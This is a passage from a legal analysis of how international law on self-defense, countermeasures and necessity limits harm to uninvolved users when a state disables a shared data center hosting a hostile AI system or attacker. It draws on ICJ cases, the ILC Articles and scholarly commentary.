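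An adviser can still reduce the uncertainty. Earlier outages are probably the best public evidence, because they show which services fail together. Hospitals, banks and government agencies sometimes name their cloud provider in contracts or annual reports. The provider or the host state could tell the adviser far more, but asking them may reveal the plan. Where the facts remain unclear, the list should give a range for each harm and state the assumption that affects it most.

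### What remains unknown about the real cases

The public record has large gaps even long after a strike. EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026) notes that Yandex did not disclose how many customers lost data or how it calculated its percentages. Meduza reported the problems with glucose monitoring, but not whether anyone became ill as a result. Deaths from a lost service are easy to miss because they look like ordinary deaths unless somebody investigates.

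Military use of the data centers is no clearer. Nobody has shown publicly that any armed force was using the Amazon data centers. Russia's defense ministry said that the data centers Russia was attacking processed intelligence for Ukraine's forces. *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports five such strikes in October, but its figures come from the same ministry.

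### An invented data center and three ways to disable it

No real case comes with a full list of harms, so this example and all its figures are invented to make the four rules easier to compare. A commercial data center in host state H has 40,000 servers. An AI system that the acting state wants to stop uses 2,000 of them, or 5%. The other 38,000 serve 1,200 customers in 30 states. These servers hold the records of 12 hospitals in H and run the systems of a company that processes 60% of card payments in third state T.

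Option 1 is to suspend the AI system's 2,000 servers remotely. Suspending them also takes down 400 other servers for 6 hours, because they share equipment with the AI system. None of the 400 belongs to the hospitals or the payment processor, and the adviser expects no deaths. This option requires the provider's help or very deep access to its network.

Option 2 is to cut the building's power and network connections for 72 hours. All 1,200 customers lose service there, but the hardware is undamaged and the data is intact when the power returns. The adviser expects 2 patients to die because their doctors cannot see their records. That estimate could come from assuming that each of the 12 hospitals treats 250 urgent cases during the outage, 3,000 in all, and that 1 in 1,500 of these patients dies because of the missing records. If the risk were 1 in 500, the estimate would be 6 deaths. Two deaths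 is only an average, so the actual number could be zero or several more than 2.

Option 3 is a missile strike on the building. The adviser expects it to kill 10 staff and 2 patients. The patient estimate is the same as for option 2 because the adviser assumes the danger is concentrated in the first three days, before the hospitals have organized paper records or restored copies elsewhere. The strike also destroys the only copy of the data on 4,000 of the other customers' servers, more than a tenth of the total. That is a much larger share than the 2.84% that Yandex's cloud lost, though the Yandex figure is a share of data, not servers.

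| Expected harm to others | Option 1: remote suspension | Option 2: power and network cut | Option 3: missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | None | 2 patients | 10 staff and 2 patients |
| Broken hardware | None | None | The building and most or all of its servers |
| Data lost for good | None | None | The only copy of the data on 4,000 servers |
| Lost service | 400 servers for 6 hours | 38,000 servers for 72 hours | 38,000 servers until customers rebuild elsewhere |
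| Effect on state T | Slight, if any | The processor of 60% of card payments is down for up to 72 hours | The same processor is down until it restarts elsewhere |
| Financial loss and inconvenience | Minor | Large, in up to 30 states | Larger and longer-lasting, in up to 30 states |

Multiplying servers by hours gives a crude measure of the lost service. The other customers would lose 2,400 server-hours under option 1 and about 2.7 million under option 2, which is 1,140 times as much. An hour lost on a game server counts the same as an hour lost on a hospital server, so this measure cannot replace the separate entries for patients and payments. Option 3 has no reliable total, because some customers would be running again elsewhere within minutes and others might never recover.

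## Self-defense: force limited to what stops the attack

A state under armed attack may use force to defend itself, but only as much as it needs to end the attack. Suppose the host state's army has rented servers in a shared data center and is using them to open floodgates in the acting state, where people downstream are drowning. Engineers need two days to replace the dams' hijacked controllers. Hospitals and shops in several countries also use the data center, and the acting state's legal adviser has to say whether the state may disable it.

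### The test in three steps

A state acting in self-defense must first show that it needs to use force. Lawyers call this condition necessity, but it is separate from the plea of necessity in the ILC Articles. Schmitt and Pakkam explain that necessity determines whether a state may use force and proportionality determines how much. For O'Meara, force is a last resort. If a software patch, a firewall or a cyber operation too mild to count as force would reliably stop the attack, the state may not use force. In the example, if the operators could disconnect the dams from the internet and work the gates by hand, the acting state would have no case for a forcible takedown.

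If force is necessary, the adviser first defines the defensive aim. A state may halt or repel an attack and, according to states that accept anticipatory self-defense, prevent an imminent one. Slides from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, ISMLLW (2024), also include preventing a repeat attack in the immediate future. Punishing the attacker or weakening it for years to come is not a defensive aim.

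Whether force is proportionate can depend on the aim it is judged against. If the acting state only has to keep the army's servers offline until the dams are secure, a two-day power cut is enough. If it also has to stop the army from attacking other dams next week, a two-day cut may achieve little, and destroying the servers starts to look necessary. The international lawyer David Kretzmer argues in *The inherent right to self-defence and proportionality in jus ad bellum* (2013) that disagreements about proportionality are often about which ends a state may pursue.

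The second step is to work out what would achieve the aim, which is largely a technical question. Most commercial data centers have backup generators, so cutting the grid supply may not stop them. If the army has a copy of its system in another region, disabling this building may not close any floodgates, in which case the acting state could not justify it as self-defense.

The third step is to compare the feasible options that would work and choose the least harmful one. Schmitt notes in his Lieber Institute essay that the word "feasible" leaves the state a wide margin of judgment. The state may consider the danger to its own forces, so it does not have to send soldiers to unplug the servers if they would probably die trying.

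The comparison is harder when the less harmful option is also less reliable. Suppose a remote shutdown of the army's servers has a 70% chance of working and a missile has a 95% chance. Neither Schmitt nor O'Meara offers a formula for weighing reliability against harm. O'Meara does consider whether peaceful alternatives to force have a reasonable chance of success. If the same standard applies between two forcible options, the acting state should probably try the shutdown first when a failed attempt would delay it by only a few minutes. It has a better argument for going straight to the missile if a failed shutdown would warn the army and let it open every gate at once.

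### Neither equal damage nor the same weapons

Roberto Ago, who had studied state responsibility for the International Law Commission, held that a response in self-defense must be proportionate to the task of repelling the attack and does not have to mirror it. Judge Higgins (1996) relied on him for this point in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, although she dissented from the International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons over other issues.

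This limit can permit more or less damage than the victim has suffered. If the floods have killed three people so far but would kill hundreds tomorrow, the acting state may do far more damage than it has suffered. If the floods have already killed hundreds but the army has stopped and shows no sign of starting again, the acting state may not use force, because there is no attack left to stop.

The defender may also use a different kind of weapon from the attacker's. Schmitt and Pakkam find this well settled among the states that have addressed it, including for cyberattacks. Poland reasons that a right to respond only by cyber means would be worthless against an attacker that hardly depends on computers. The duty to take the least harmful effective option still applies, so in Schmitt's view a state may not fire a missile if a cyber operation would stop the attack with less destruction.

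The size of the attack still matters somewhat. The ISMLLW slides reject matching harm against harm, but also state that the defense should be roughly commensurate with the scale of the attack. These statements are compatible if scale is only evidence of how much force the defender needs, since a small attack usually takes little force to stop. They conflict when a small attack is hard to stop, for example because the attacker's few virtual machines keep moving around a large building. The means-end test would then allow more force than the size of the attack suggests.

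### Three decisions of the International Court of Justice

In the early 1980s the United States armed rebels in Nicaragua, mined the country's ports and attacked its oil installations. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, and said Nicaragua was arming rebels there. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice rejected the claim because it found that there had been no armed attack on El Salvador. The Court also found the American measures unnecessary, because they began months after El Salvador's government had beaten back the rebels' main offensive. It held that the mining and the attacks on ports and oil installations could not have been proportionate to Nicaragua's aid to the rebels, whatever the exact scale of that aid. It also objected that the United States had continued its measures long after any armed attack could have ended.

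The mines had effects well beyond the Nicaraguan government. They injured people, damaged property and helped to raise marine insurance rates, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. The Court did not mention these effects in its reasoning on proportionality in self-defense, though it did find that the United States had breached a separate duty to Nicaragua not to interrupt peaceful maritime commerce. The shipping companies that paid higher premiums were in much the same position as uninvolved users of a data center.

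The second case arose from the war between Iran and Iraq, when the United States twice attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. The first attack, in October 1987, followed a missile strike on an American-flagged tanker. The second came in April 1988, after a mine badly damaged an American warship without killing anyone. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice (2003) found that the United States had not proved an armed attack by Iran or shown that its own attacks were necessary. The Court said the first attack might have been proportionate if it had been necessary. The second could not have been, because the Court assessed it as part of a larger operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft.

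This is the main judicial authority for assessing the whole operation. A state that disables a data center on Monday and bombs the host state's ports on Tuesday has to justify both as one response. Duration also matters, as *Nicaragua* shows. Once engineers have secured the dams, the acting state needs a new reason to keep the building without power. This rule therefore favors reversible methods where they would work, such as cutting power that can be restored after two days, over destroying the building with a missile.

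*Oil Platforms* helps the neighbors of a target as little as *Nicaragua* does. James Green notes in *The Oil Platforms Case* that the first attack also damaged a second group of platforms, connected to the first group by a submarine pipeline. The second attack stopped production at two complexes for years. The International Court of Justice considered the effect on oil production under a 1955 treaty on freedom of commerce between Iran and the United States, but did not count it when assessing proportionality.

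The International Court of Justice (1996) came closer to counting wider effects in its advisory opinion *Nuclear Weapons*. Some states argued that the danger of escalation and devastation was so great that no nuclear response could be proportionate. The Court declined to measure the danger or to rule out a nuclear response in all circumstances, but it told states to bear the "profound risks" in mind when judging whether one would be proportionate. It also held that states must consider the environment when assessing what is necessary and proportionate "in the pursuit of legitimate military objectives".

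The relevance of that last passage to self-defense is debatable. It follows a sentence about the right of self-defense, which suggests that the Court had the self-defense test in mind. But "military objectives" is a term from humanitarian law, and a few paragraphs later the Court tied environmental factors to the law of armed conflict. The remark about profound risks is clearer because it appears in the discussion of self-defense, but it concerns weapons that the Court considered unlike any others.

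None of these decisions applied the proportionality test to a state that had proved an armed attack. *Nuclear Weapons* concerned no particular attack, and in *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* the Court had already rejected the claim of self-defense on other grounds. In those two cases it also compared the response with the size of the original wrong, whereas the means-end test would compare it with what the defender needed. The Court did not explain this comparison, which may simply have been a quick way of showing that the United States had done far more than defense required.

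### Whether civilian harm counts by itself

The cases allow two views of how harm to bystanders fits into the proportionality test. Schmitt considers it only when choosing between effective options, and holds that any further limit on civilian harm comes from humanitarian law. O’Meara treats achieving the defensive aim as the main consideration, but also requires that the operation as a whole not be excessive in its effects on civilians, the interests of other states and the international community. He calls civilian harm the clearest indicator that a response is disproportionate.

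In his account of the test, Schmitt cites Yoram Dinstein, who describes proportionality as a standard of reasonableness, and Kretzmer, who calls it a means-end test. In *The inherent right to self-defence and proportionality in jus ad bellum*, Kretzmer agrees that the main question is whether the force was necessary, but he also sees a place for what he calls narrow proportionality, which compares the harm the force causes with its benefit to the state using it. He suggests that lawyers have neglected this comparison because they assume it belongs only to humanitarian law.

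O'Meara bases the wider test on his 2021 book on necessity and proportionality, and his chapter on cyber operations mostly refers readers to that book. *Nuclear Weapons* gives his view some judicial support, for the reasons above. *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* support his view that the whole operation should be assessed, but not that civilian harm should count.

The best argument for Schmitt's position is that a state should not have to endure an armed attack because the attacker has surrounded itself with civilians. An army that knew its enemy could not strike a building with 1,000 tenants would have good reason to rent servers there. But humanitarian law can already prohibit such a strike, which weakens the argument. The International Court of Justice said in *Nuclear Weapons* that force proportionate under the law of self-defense must also comply with humanitarian law.

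Schmitt's supporters can reply that this is why self-defense needs no second limit on civilian harm. O'Meara's view is strongest where humanitarian law leaves a gap. Schmitt sees no basis in current humanitarian law for adding up the civilian harm from many attacks and comparing it with the advantage of the campaign. Ten strikes on ten data centers could therefore each pass the humanitarian test, even if together they left a country without working hospitals or banks. O'Meara would count that total under self-defense, which is a natural place for it because the self-defense test covers the whole defensive operation. His view also protects other states' interests, such as their neutrality, which are not part of the humanitarian formula.

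O'Meara's test is less clear about when harm becomes excessive. Kretzmer's at least specifies the two quantities to compare. If the floods would drown 500 people and the takedown would probably lead to the deaths of 2 hospital patients, the harm is very unlikely to be excessive on any view. If the floods would drown 5 people and the takedown would kill 50, the harm is probably excessive under Kretzmer's and O'Meara's tests. Schmitt would still find the takedown proportionate in self-defense if nothing gentler would work, and would assess the 50 deaths under humanitarian law. Most real cases would fall between these two, and an adviser applying O'Meara's test to them would have a question to consider but no threshold for answering it.

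### What each view means for uninvolved users

On both views, cutting off the whole building is disproportionate if suspending the army's servers would stop the attack just as well, even if the other tenants in the host state would lose only a few hours of service. If nothing less drastic would work, the harm to those tenants matters only under O'Meara's test, and the result can depend on how many there are and what they would lose.

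Schmitt compares options simply by the harm they cause, so an outage for users in third states should count the same as one nearby. O'Meara separately assesses harm to other states' public systems, infrastructure and legal interests. If a takedown would stop tax collection in a neutral country, the acting state would have to weigh that loss even if it had no alternative to the takedown. A foreign shop's lost sales are less clearly an interest of its state, but they could still count toward the overall harm to civilians.

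No court has chosen between the two views, and an acting state will prefer Schmitt's. A careful adviser would apply the narrower test first, since a takedown that fails it is unlawful under either view. If the takedown passes, the adviser should add up the harm from the whole operation and consider whether other governments would call it excessive, because they are more likely than any court to judge it.

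### Aiming at the source of the attack

The law of self-defense restricts the targets of force as well as the amount. O'Meara argues that necessity requires force, in principle, to be aimed at the source of the armed attack and confined to military targets connected with it. Green and Waters (2015), in *Military Targeting in the Context of Self-Defence Actions*, also find that the law of self-defense limits force to military targets. This limit is separate from the one in humanitarian law, although they usually start from humanitarian law's definition of a military target.

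In *Oil Platforms* the International Court of Justice treated the nature of the target as one aspect of necessity and proportionality. The United States argued that the platforms gathered intelligence and served as bases for attacks on shipping. The Court was not convinced, and noted that the United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but never about military activity on the platforms. It also noted that American forces had hit one platform as a "target of opportunity", without first identifying it as an appropriate military target. A state that strikes a data center because its planes happen to be nearby would face the same criticism.

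In the dam example, the army's servers are plainly a source of the attack, but the hospital's servers in the same hall are not. Cutting power to the whole hall probably still aims at the source, and the harm to the other tenants is a matter of proportionality. O'Meara considers that a computer worm that copies itself into systems beyond the attacker's would on its face fail the requirement to aim at the source. A power cut is different because the acting state can direct it at a known building. A strike on a power station that supplies a whole district is harder to defend, since the attack does not come from the station.

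Schmitt also allows a state to strike other military assets that the attacker values, to make it stop, provided the operation remains proportionate. This wider choice of targets could help uninvolved users. If sinking an empty patrol boat would persuade the host state to call off its army, the acting state could leave the shared data center alone. O'Meara's stricter rule tends to direct force at the place the attack comes from, which civilians share in this example.

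### Harm too unpredictable to estimate

Both views assume that the acting state can estimate the harm, at least roughly. O'Meara warns that it cannot do so for some cyber weapons, because military and civilian networks are connected and malware can spread in ways its makers did not intend. If nobody can put limits on the possible harm, especially to civilians, the proportionality requirement may be impossible to satisfy. The law of self-defense would then prohibit that weapon, even if a different one would be lawful.

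This goes further than the International Court of Justice, which did not treat unmeasured risk as an automatic bar in *Nuclear Weapons*. It also depends on O'Meara's wider test. For Schmitt, unpredictable harm would be a reason to prefer another effective option, but it could not rule out the only one available.

O'Meara's warning would not rule out every takedown of a data center whose customer list is secret. The adviser can still estimate a range for the harm from cutting power to one building, because the effects usually have an outer limit, but the harm from malware that spreads through the provider's management software to other regions may have no limit. The warning could also apply to physical attacks, although O'Meara wrote it about cyber weapons. For example, a missile that destroys a password service shared by several regions could lock out an unknown number of distant customers.

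O'Meara advises defenders to limit their first cyber operations until they understand the full threat, because they might otherwise go further than the attack turns out to justify. Starting small would also show which services fail along with the target. But a defender can start small only if it has time, and in the dam example people are already drowning.

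## Countermeasures: harm commensurate with the injury suffered

Between April and June 2022, ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, crippled much of Costa Rica's government. Tax and customs systems stopped, exporters lost millions of dollars, teachers went unpaid, and doctors could not open patients' records. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, uses the attacks to show what a victim can do when it has no right to use force. The attackers were two criminal groups based in Russia, and Dias leaves open whether any state was responsible. If a state was responsible, Costa Rica could have tried to disable the servers that launched the ransomware. If those servers had been in a shared data center, Article 51 of the ILC Articles would have limited the harm Costa Rica could do to the other tenants' state.

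Under Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility, countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury the acting state has already suffered, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights at stake. Proportionality in self-defense instead depends on what would stop the attack.

### The three parts of the test

The injury suffered is roughly the total damage. For Costa Rica, it would include lost tax revenue, exporters' losses and delayed medical treatment. In *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese and a European team of lawyers agree that a state can take countermeasures without having suffered physical damage, though the European team thinks the lack of physical damage may affect what is proportionate.

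The gravity of the wrongful act can differ even when the damage is the same. The host state presumably commits a graver wrong if its intelligence service causes a hospital outage on purpose than if its police are slow to stop criminals who cause one.

The rights in question belong to both states. Schmitt explains in his Lieber Institute essay that the acting state must consider the importance of both its own right, which the wrong affected, and the host state's right, which the countermeasure will affect. Costa Rica would therefore weigh its right to run its own tax and health systems against the host state's rights over computers on its territory.

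The word "commensurate" is stricter than the Commission's earlier wording. Its 1996 draft required only that a countermeasure not be "out of proportion" to the gravity of the wrong and its effects. The Commission explains in its commentary that such a negative test might leave states too much latitude. It also concedes that nobody can determine precisely what is proportionate.

### How tribunals have compared the harms

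The test grew out of the older law of reprisals, which allowed force. In October 1914, while Portugal was still neutral, a German official and two German officers died in a shooting at the Portuguese fort of Naulilaa in Angola. The governor of German South West Africa ordered reprisals, and his troops destroyed six Portuguese forts and posts, as *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929) recounts. The Portuguese army retreated, local people rose up and looted the abandoned region, and Portugal had to send an expedition to retake it. In 1928 an arbitral tribunal rejected Germany's claim that the reprisals were lawful. It held that reprisals "out of all proportion to the act motivating them" were unlawful, but did not decide whether a reprisal must roughly match the wrong.

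The tribunal also held Germany liable for part of the indirect harm because it found further harm foreseeable. By the same reasoning, a state whose takedown was unlawful might owe compensation for a hospital's losses, even if the hospital was only a customer of one of the data center's customers.

A 1978 dispute between France and the United States over airline service shaped the modern test. The American airline Pan Am planned six flights a week from the US West Coast to Paris, switching to a smaller plane in London. France argued that a 1946 treaty did not permit the switch. On May 3 French police surrounded a Pan Am plane at Orly airport and sent it back to London without letting anyone off. The United States then ordered Air France to stop its three flights a week between Los Angeles and Paris for as long as France kept Pan Am out. The award, in the United Nations' *Air Service Agreement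 of 27 March 1946* (1978), records that on the day before this ban was due to start, the two governments agreed to arbitrate. The commentary on Article 51 nevertheless reads as if the ban took effect.

The tribunal took account of both Pan Am's losses and those the French airlines would have suffered, so it counted private companies' losses when comparing the harm to two states. But it did not think comparing losses was enough. The United States had similar air treaties with many other countries, so the tribunal also considered how much the disputed principle mattered to that wider policy. On this basis it found the American ban not "clearly disproportionate", though it admitted that the evidence allowed only a very approximate judgment. Paul Reuter, one of the three arbitrators, accepted the method but had serious doubts about the result. He wanted the tribunal to consider questions of principle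 in light of their probable effects.

In its reasoning on the ban, the tribunal discussed only the airlines and the two governments, not the passengers. Air France's flights stopped in Montreal, so the ban could have stranded travelers in Canada, which had no part in the dispute. The tribunal did call the air network an extremely sensitive system, in which a disturbance can have wide and unforeseeable consequences, but it treated this as a reason to settle such disputes quickly and did not use it to limit countermeasures. Disturbances in cloud computing can have similar consequences.

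*Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico* (2007) is more helpful to bystanders. Mexico believed that the United States was violating NAFTA, their free-trade agreement, and taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar. Companies that made corn syrup in Mexico challenged the tax. According to the United Nations summary of the award, the tribunal held that the tax was disproportionate because Mexico could have pressed the United States in ways that did not impair the protection it owed to investors.

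This makes the availability of less harmful alternatives part of the proportionality test, much as in self-defense. If freezing the host government's assets would work equally well, the award gives the acting state a reason not to disable a data center that private businesses use. The data center's tenants would still have a weaker case than the corn syrup companies, because NAFTA protected investors in Mexico from the Mexican government, while a clinic that rents servers in the host state will rarely have a treaty protecting it from the acting state.

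### The Danube and the shared data center

*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) is the closest case to one involving a shared facility. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later refused to complete the project, and Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river through its own territory. The International Court of Justice found that Hungary's refusal was an unjustified breach, but that the diversion was disproportionate and therefore not a lawful countermeasure. The diversion had deprived Hungary of an equitable and reasonable share of the river and was still affecting the ecology of the Szigetköz, a Hungarian region along the river.

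The Court based its decision on the character of Hungary's right rather than on a comparison of figures. It cited a 1929 judgment that all states along a navigable river have equal rights to use it. The Chinese team in the report by Chen and colleagues finds the Court's criteria unclear in practice, because judgments about quantity are hard to combine with judgments about importance.

A lawyer for the host state could argue that a takedown resembles the diversion of the Danube. In both cases, one state seizes control of something that many others depend on and harms others who have no part in the dispute, such as farmers in the Szigetköz or a hospital whose servers are in the rack next to the AI system.

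But the analogy is weak on the point that decided the case. Hungary had a legal right to a share of the Danube. A commercial data center usually belongs to a company, sits in one state and serves its customers under contracts, so other states have no comparable right to a share of it. Czechoslovakia also took the water for its own use, whereas a takedown gives the acting state no extra computing power. The analogy would fit better if several governments owned and used the data center under a treaty, because shutting it down to pressure one of them would also deprive the others of their shares. For an ordinary data center, the Court's treatment of ecological harm is more useful. The Court counted that harm as part of Hungary's loss without putting a price on it, and an adviser can treat a hospital's missing records the same way.

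### Injury suffered and disasters still to come

Suppose the host state's intelligence service runs an AI agent from a shared data center, and the agent has shut down the acting state's land registry for two days. Engineers in the acting state believe the agent could disable the national power grid next month and that thousands of people might die. Under Article 51, the injury suffered is two days without a land registry. Dias and both teams in the report by Chen and colleagues agree that a state may not take countermeasures in anticipation of a wrong, and the two teams say explicitly that this holds even if the wrong is imminent. The acting state could probably justify suspending the agent's own servers, but it would struggle to justify cutting off 1,000 businesses for a week.

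Countermeasures are a poor tool against the AI dangers that worry people most. If a rival's AI project is alarming but has breached no obligation, a state cannot take countermeasures against it. If the project has breached an obligation but caused only a small injury, the state can take only a mild countermeasure, however bad the next injury might be.

Dias allows some flexibility when attacks are closely connected. If an agent is attacking 50 hospitals one after another and has reached the tenth, the acting state may be able to treat the campaign as a single continuing wrong and respond before the next attack. That helps with timing, but the permitted amount of harm still depends mainly on what happened to the first ten hospitals.

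A more ambitious argument starts from the importance of the rule that the host state broke. Suppose a treaty forbids states to train very powerful AI systems without inspections, and the host state secretly trains one. Nobody has been hurt yet, but the treaty exists to prevent a catastrophe. Under the commentary, the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects counts, and *Air Service* shows that a question of principle can matter as well as money. Reuter's remark also supports the argument, because the probable effect of letting states ignore such a treaty could be very serious.

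The importance of the rule probably raises the limit, but it is uncertain by how much. In the commentary reprinted by the United Nations, the Commission says that Article 51 relates proportionality primarily to the injury suffered, with the other two factors also taken into account. The principle in *Air Service* also supported only a temporary ban on some flights, and the only costs the tribunal mentioned were commercial. Using it to justify an outage in hospitals would extend it much further. In the treaty example, disabling the chips that run the forbidden training looks commensurate. Disabling the neighbors' servers as well would be much harder to defend, unless the neighbors stood to lose very little.

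The United States, Ireland and Japan have argued that proportionality should also reflect what it takes to make the wrongdoer comply, and Dias finds the same approach in Denmark's position and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. On this view, if the host state would ignore a small measure, a larger one could be proportionate even if it did more harm than the original wrong. Under the Commission's commentary, however, proportionality limits even measures that serve the proper purpose, so a countermeasure can be disproportionate even if nothing milder would work. Dias agrees with the Commission, warning that the other approach could legitimize excessive measures and escalate conflicts. The Commission's reading also fits the text better, since Article 51 mentions the injury but not what would be effective.

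### Users in the host state

Under Article 51, the losses of patients and shopkeepers in the host state count as part of the countermeasure's effect on that state, not separately. *Air Service* supports including private companies' losses, so an adviser should include losses to the host state's hospitals and businesses in the comparison even if its government owns none of them. This protects patients and shopkeepers better than Schmitt's version of self-defense does, because their losses can make a countermeasure unlawful even when the acting state has no less harmful option.

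Counting harm to people as harm to their state also has a harsh consequence for people who did nothing wrong. If the host state's agents shut down the acting state's pension payments for three days, doing the same to the host state's pensioners looks commensurate. Both teams in the report by Chen and colleagues think that responding in kind may make proportionality easier to establish. The Chinese team adds that the same measure can do different amounts of harm, since an internet outage affects a country with advanced networks very differently from one without them.

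A state taking countermeasures does not have to target the data center. In his Lieber Institute essay, Schmitt gives the example of a state whose navy repeatedly violates another state's territorial sea, and says the victim may respond against the assets of the wrongdoer's interior ministry. Similarly, a state attacked from a shared data center could suspend payments it owes to the host government, which would spare the other tenants.

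But suspending payments would not stop the AI system unless the host state gave in. A takedown might stop it whatever the host state decides, so it may not be a countermeasure, because Article 49 permits countermeasures only "in order to induce" compliance. Dias argues that such direct action qualifies, since it is sometimes the only way to get a state to comply and is hard to separate from indirect pressure. That seems reasonable when the host state still has something to do, such as removing the attacker's other accounts. It is less convincing if the takedown ends the wrong completely and the acting state wants nothing more.

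### Users in third states

A countermeasure excuses a breach only toward the host state, but it may still hurt others indirectly. In its commentary on Article 49, in the United Nations chapter *Countermeasures*, the Commission accepts that such effects "cannot be entirely avoided". A state may suspend a trade agreement with a wrongdoer even if some companies go bankrupt as a result. If it suspends transit rights, other states may suffer, but they can complain only if they have rights of their own in the matter.

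The commentary on Article 51 gives third states slightly more, because it says that the acting state "may" consider their position in judging proportionality. It leaves unclear whether the state must do so. In the report by Chen and colleagues, the European team is inclined to include indirect effects on third parties in the assessment. The Chinese team says that the acting state should prefer measures with little incidental impact on other states or take steps to reduce the harm.

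The two approaches can give different results. Suppose the only effective takedown also cuts off 200 clinics in a third state. On the European approach, the harm to the clinics could make the takedown disproportionate. On the Chinese team's advice, it might still be allowed if the acting state did what it could to soften the effects, perhaps by giving the clinics time to copy their records. The European approach fits the commentary better, because considering other states' positions would be pointless if doing so could never change the answer. However, a single sentence of commentary is weak authority, and the *Air Service* tribunal approved the American ban without mentioning Canada.

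Chen and colleagues note that if the takedown also violates a third state's rights, that state may take proportionate countermeasures of its own. The takedown could therefore start several new disputes.

Dias suggests that some effects may be so unforeseeable or remote that the acting state has not caused a breach. This is more lenient than Schmitt's view that even a reasonable mistake probably does not excuse a violation of sovereignty. But it would rarely help a state that disables a large commercial data center, because the state should have expected some foreign customers even if it could not have named them. Dias also thinks cyber countermeasures require extra precaution because they can spread to unintended targets, so the acting state should work out the possible consequences well in advance.

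### Reversible measures and human rights

Article 49 also requires the acting state to choose, "as far as possible", measures that let it resume its obligations later. If it has several lawful and effective options, it should pick one that allows this. Dias adds that it need not choose the most reversible option, and that some lasting effects, such as lost revenue, are acceptable. A power cut usually meets this standard because the building can reopen, although the shops will not recover their lost sales. Wiping every drive does not meet it if the acting state could have locked the servers and handed over the key once the host state complied. The Commission warns in the commentary in *Countermeasures* that irreparable damage to the responsible state could amount to punishment, which is not a permitted purpose.

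A state that wants to destroy a dangerous AI model for good might not be able to justify this as a countermeasure. Deleting the only copy is irreversible, so the acting state would have to explain why locking the model away would not be effective. It might argue that the host state would start using the model again. But countermeasures must end once the host state has stopped its wrongful conduct and repaired the harm, so a lasting ban on the model would need another legal basis.

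Some harm is prohibited even if it is commensurate with the injury. Article 50 protects fundamental human rights, and lawyers generally agree that these include the right to life but disagree about how many others they include. The European team in the report by Chen and colleagues would add rights that people need for survival, but doubts that internet access is one of them. A takedown that deprives intensive-care patients of treatment is therefore much more objectionable than one that blocks social media. For Dias, the main question is whether the takedown would breach the acting state's own human rights obligations. Lawyers disagree about how far those obligations extend beyond the state's borders, so they may not cover patients in another country.

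### States' positions on cyber countermeasures

Most governments that have published views on international law in cyberspace accept countermeasures there, and most of those that accept them are developed states. According to Chen and colleagues, at least nine states, including Canada, Germany, Japan and the United States, say that a state may respond to a wrongful cyber act with non-cyber countermeasures, or to a wrongful non-cyber act with cyber countermeasures. Brazil has questioned whether the Commission's rules on countermeasures go beyond existing custom. Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Pakistan and the African Union have published positions on cyberspace that do not address countermeasures.

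China strongly opposed cyber countermeasures at the United Nations in 2017, fearing abuse and escalation. Chen and colleagues, a Chinese team, report that China has since dropped its strong opposition and now usually stays silent, partly because it may need the same legal argument to defend its own measures against foreign sanctions. The team would accept cyber countermeasures only if the safeguards against abuse work as well online as they do elsewhere.

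Governments rarely call their actions countermeasures, so there is little practice showing how they would weigh harm to a data center's other tenants. Dias identifies the European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument as an exception. It lets the EU take countermeasures when another state uses unlawful economic pressure against it.

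## Necessity: no serious impairment of others' essential interests

A state can plead necessity against a host state that has done nothing wrong. *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which the pressure in a Norwegian gas pipeline begins to swing and engineers expect the pipe to burst within hours. Specialists trace malware in the control system to a server near Moscow. They could destroy the server remotely, but they cannot establish who owns it. Norway could not justify destroying it as a countermeasure, because it cannot show that Russia is behind the malware or failed in a duty to stop it. The plea of necessity does not require Norway to show either.

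If the specialists don't know who owns the server, they probably don't know who else uses it. It might belong to a cloud provider and also hold a clinic's records. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) stresses that a response may harm states that had no part in creating the threat. To limit what those states may have to accept, Article 25 of the ILC Articles requires the acting state to meet five main conditions. The fourth, which forbids serious impairment of other states' essential interests, matters most to uninvolved users. The plea probably cannot excuse force, so it is mainly relevant to remote shutdowns and power cuts that fall short of it.

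### An essential interest in grave and imminent peril

Older law excused a state from an obligation only if meeting it would have endangered the state's existence. In 1912 the Ottoman Empire argued before an arbitral tribunal that its terrible finances excused its late payment of a war indemnity to Russia. The tribunal accepted that the finances were terrible but rejected the excuse, because paying the sum of about six million francs would not have threatened the empire's survival. Sloane (2012), in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, thinks Article 25 would probably have excused the delay, since it protects any essential interest. The International Law Commission declined to define "essential interest" because what is essential depends on the circumstances.

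Governments have been a little more specific about which interests are essential. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a web page from a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, collects the positions of eight states that accept the plea in cyberspace. The Netherlands counts the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system as essential. Germany considers how much the country depends on the affected infrastructure, and always treats protecting its citizens from serious physical harm as essential. But according to Arimatsu and Schmitt, a government cannot make something essential merely by listing it as critical infrastructure. A port, for example, may be essential to a country that imports most of its food and medicine by sea, but not to one that brings them in overland.

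These positions mostly concern what a state may protect. Article 25 also uses "essential interest" for what the acting state may not seriously impair. If the acting state's banking system is essential when an AI system threatens it, the host state's is presumably essential too when a takedown would disable it.

The peril must be grave. The Dutch government says that mere inconvenience does not qualify, but that the damage need not be physical. It suggests the loss of nearly the entire internet, or severe shocks to financial markets, could be enough. In Germany's view, the more a country depends on an interest, the less grave the peril has to be.

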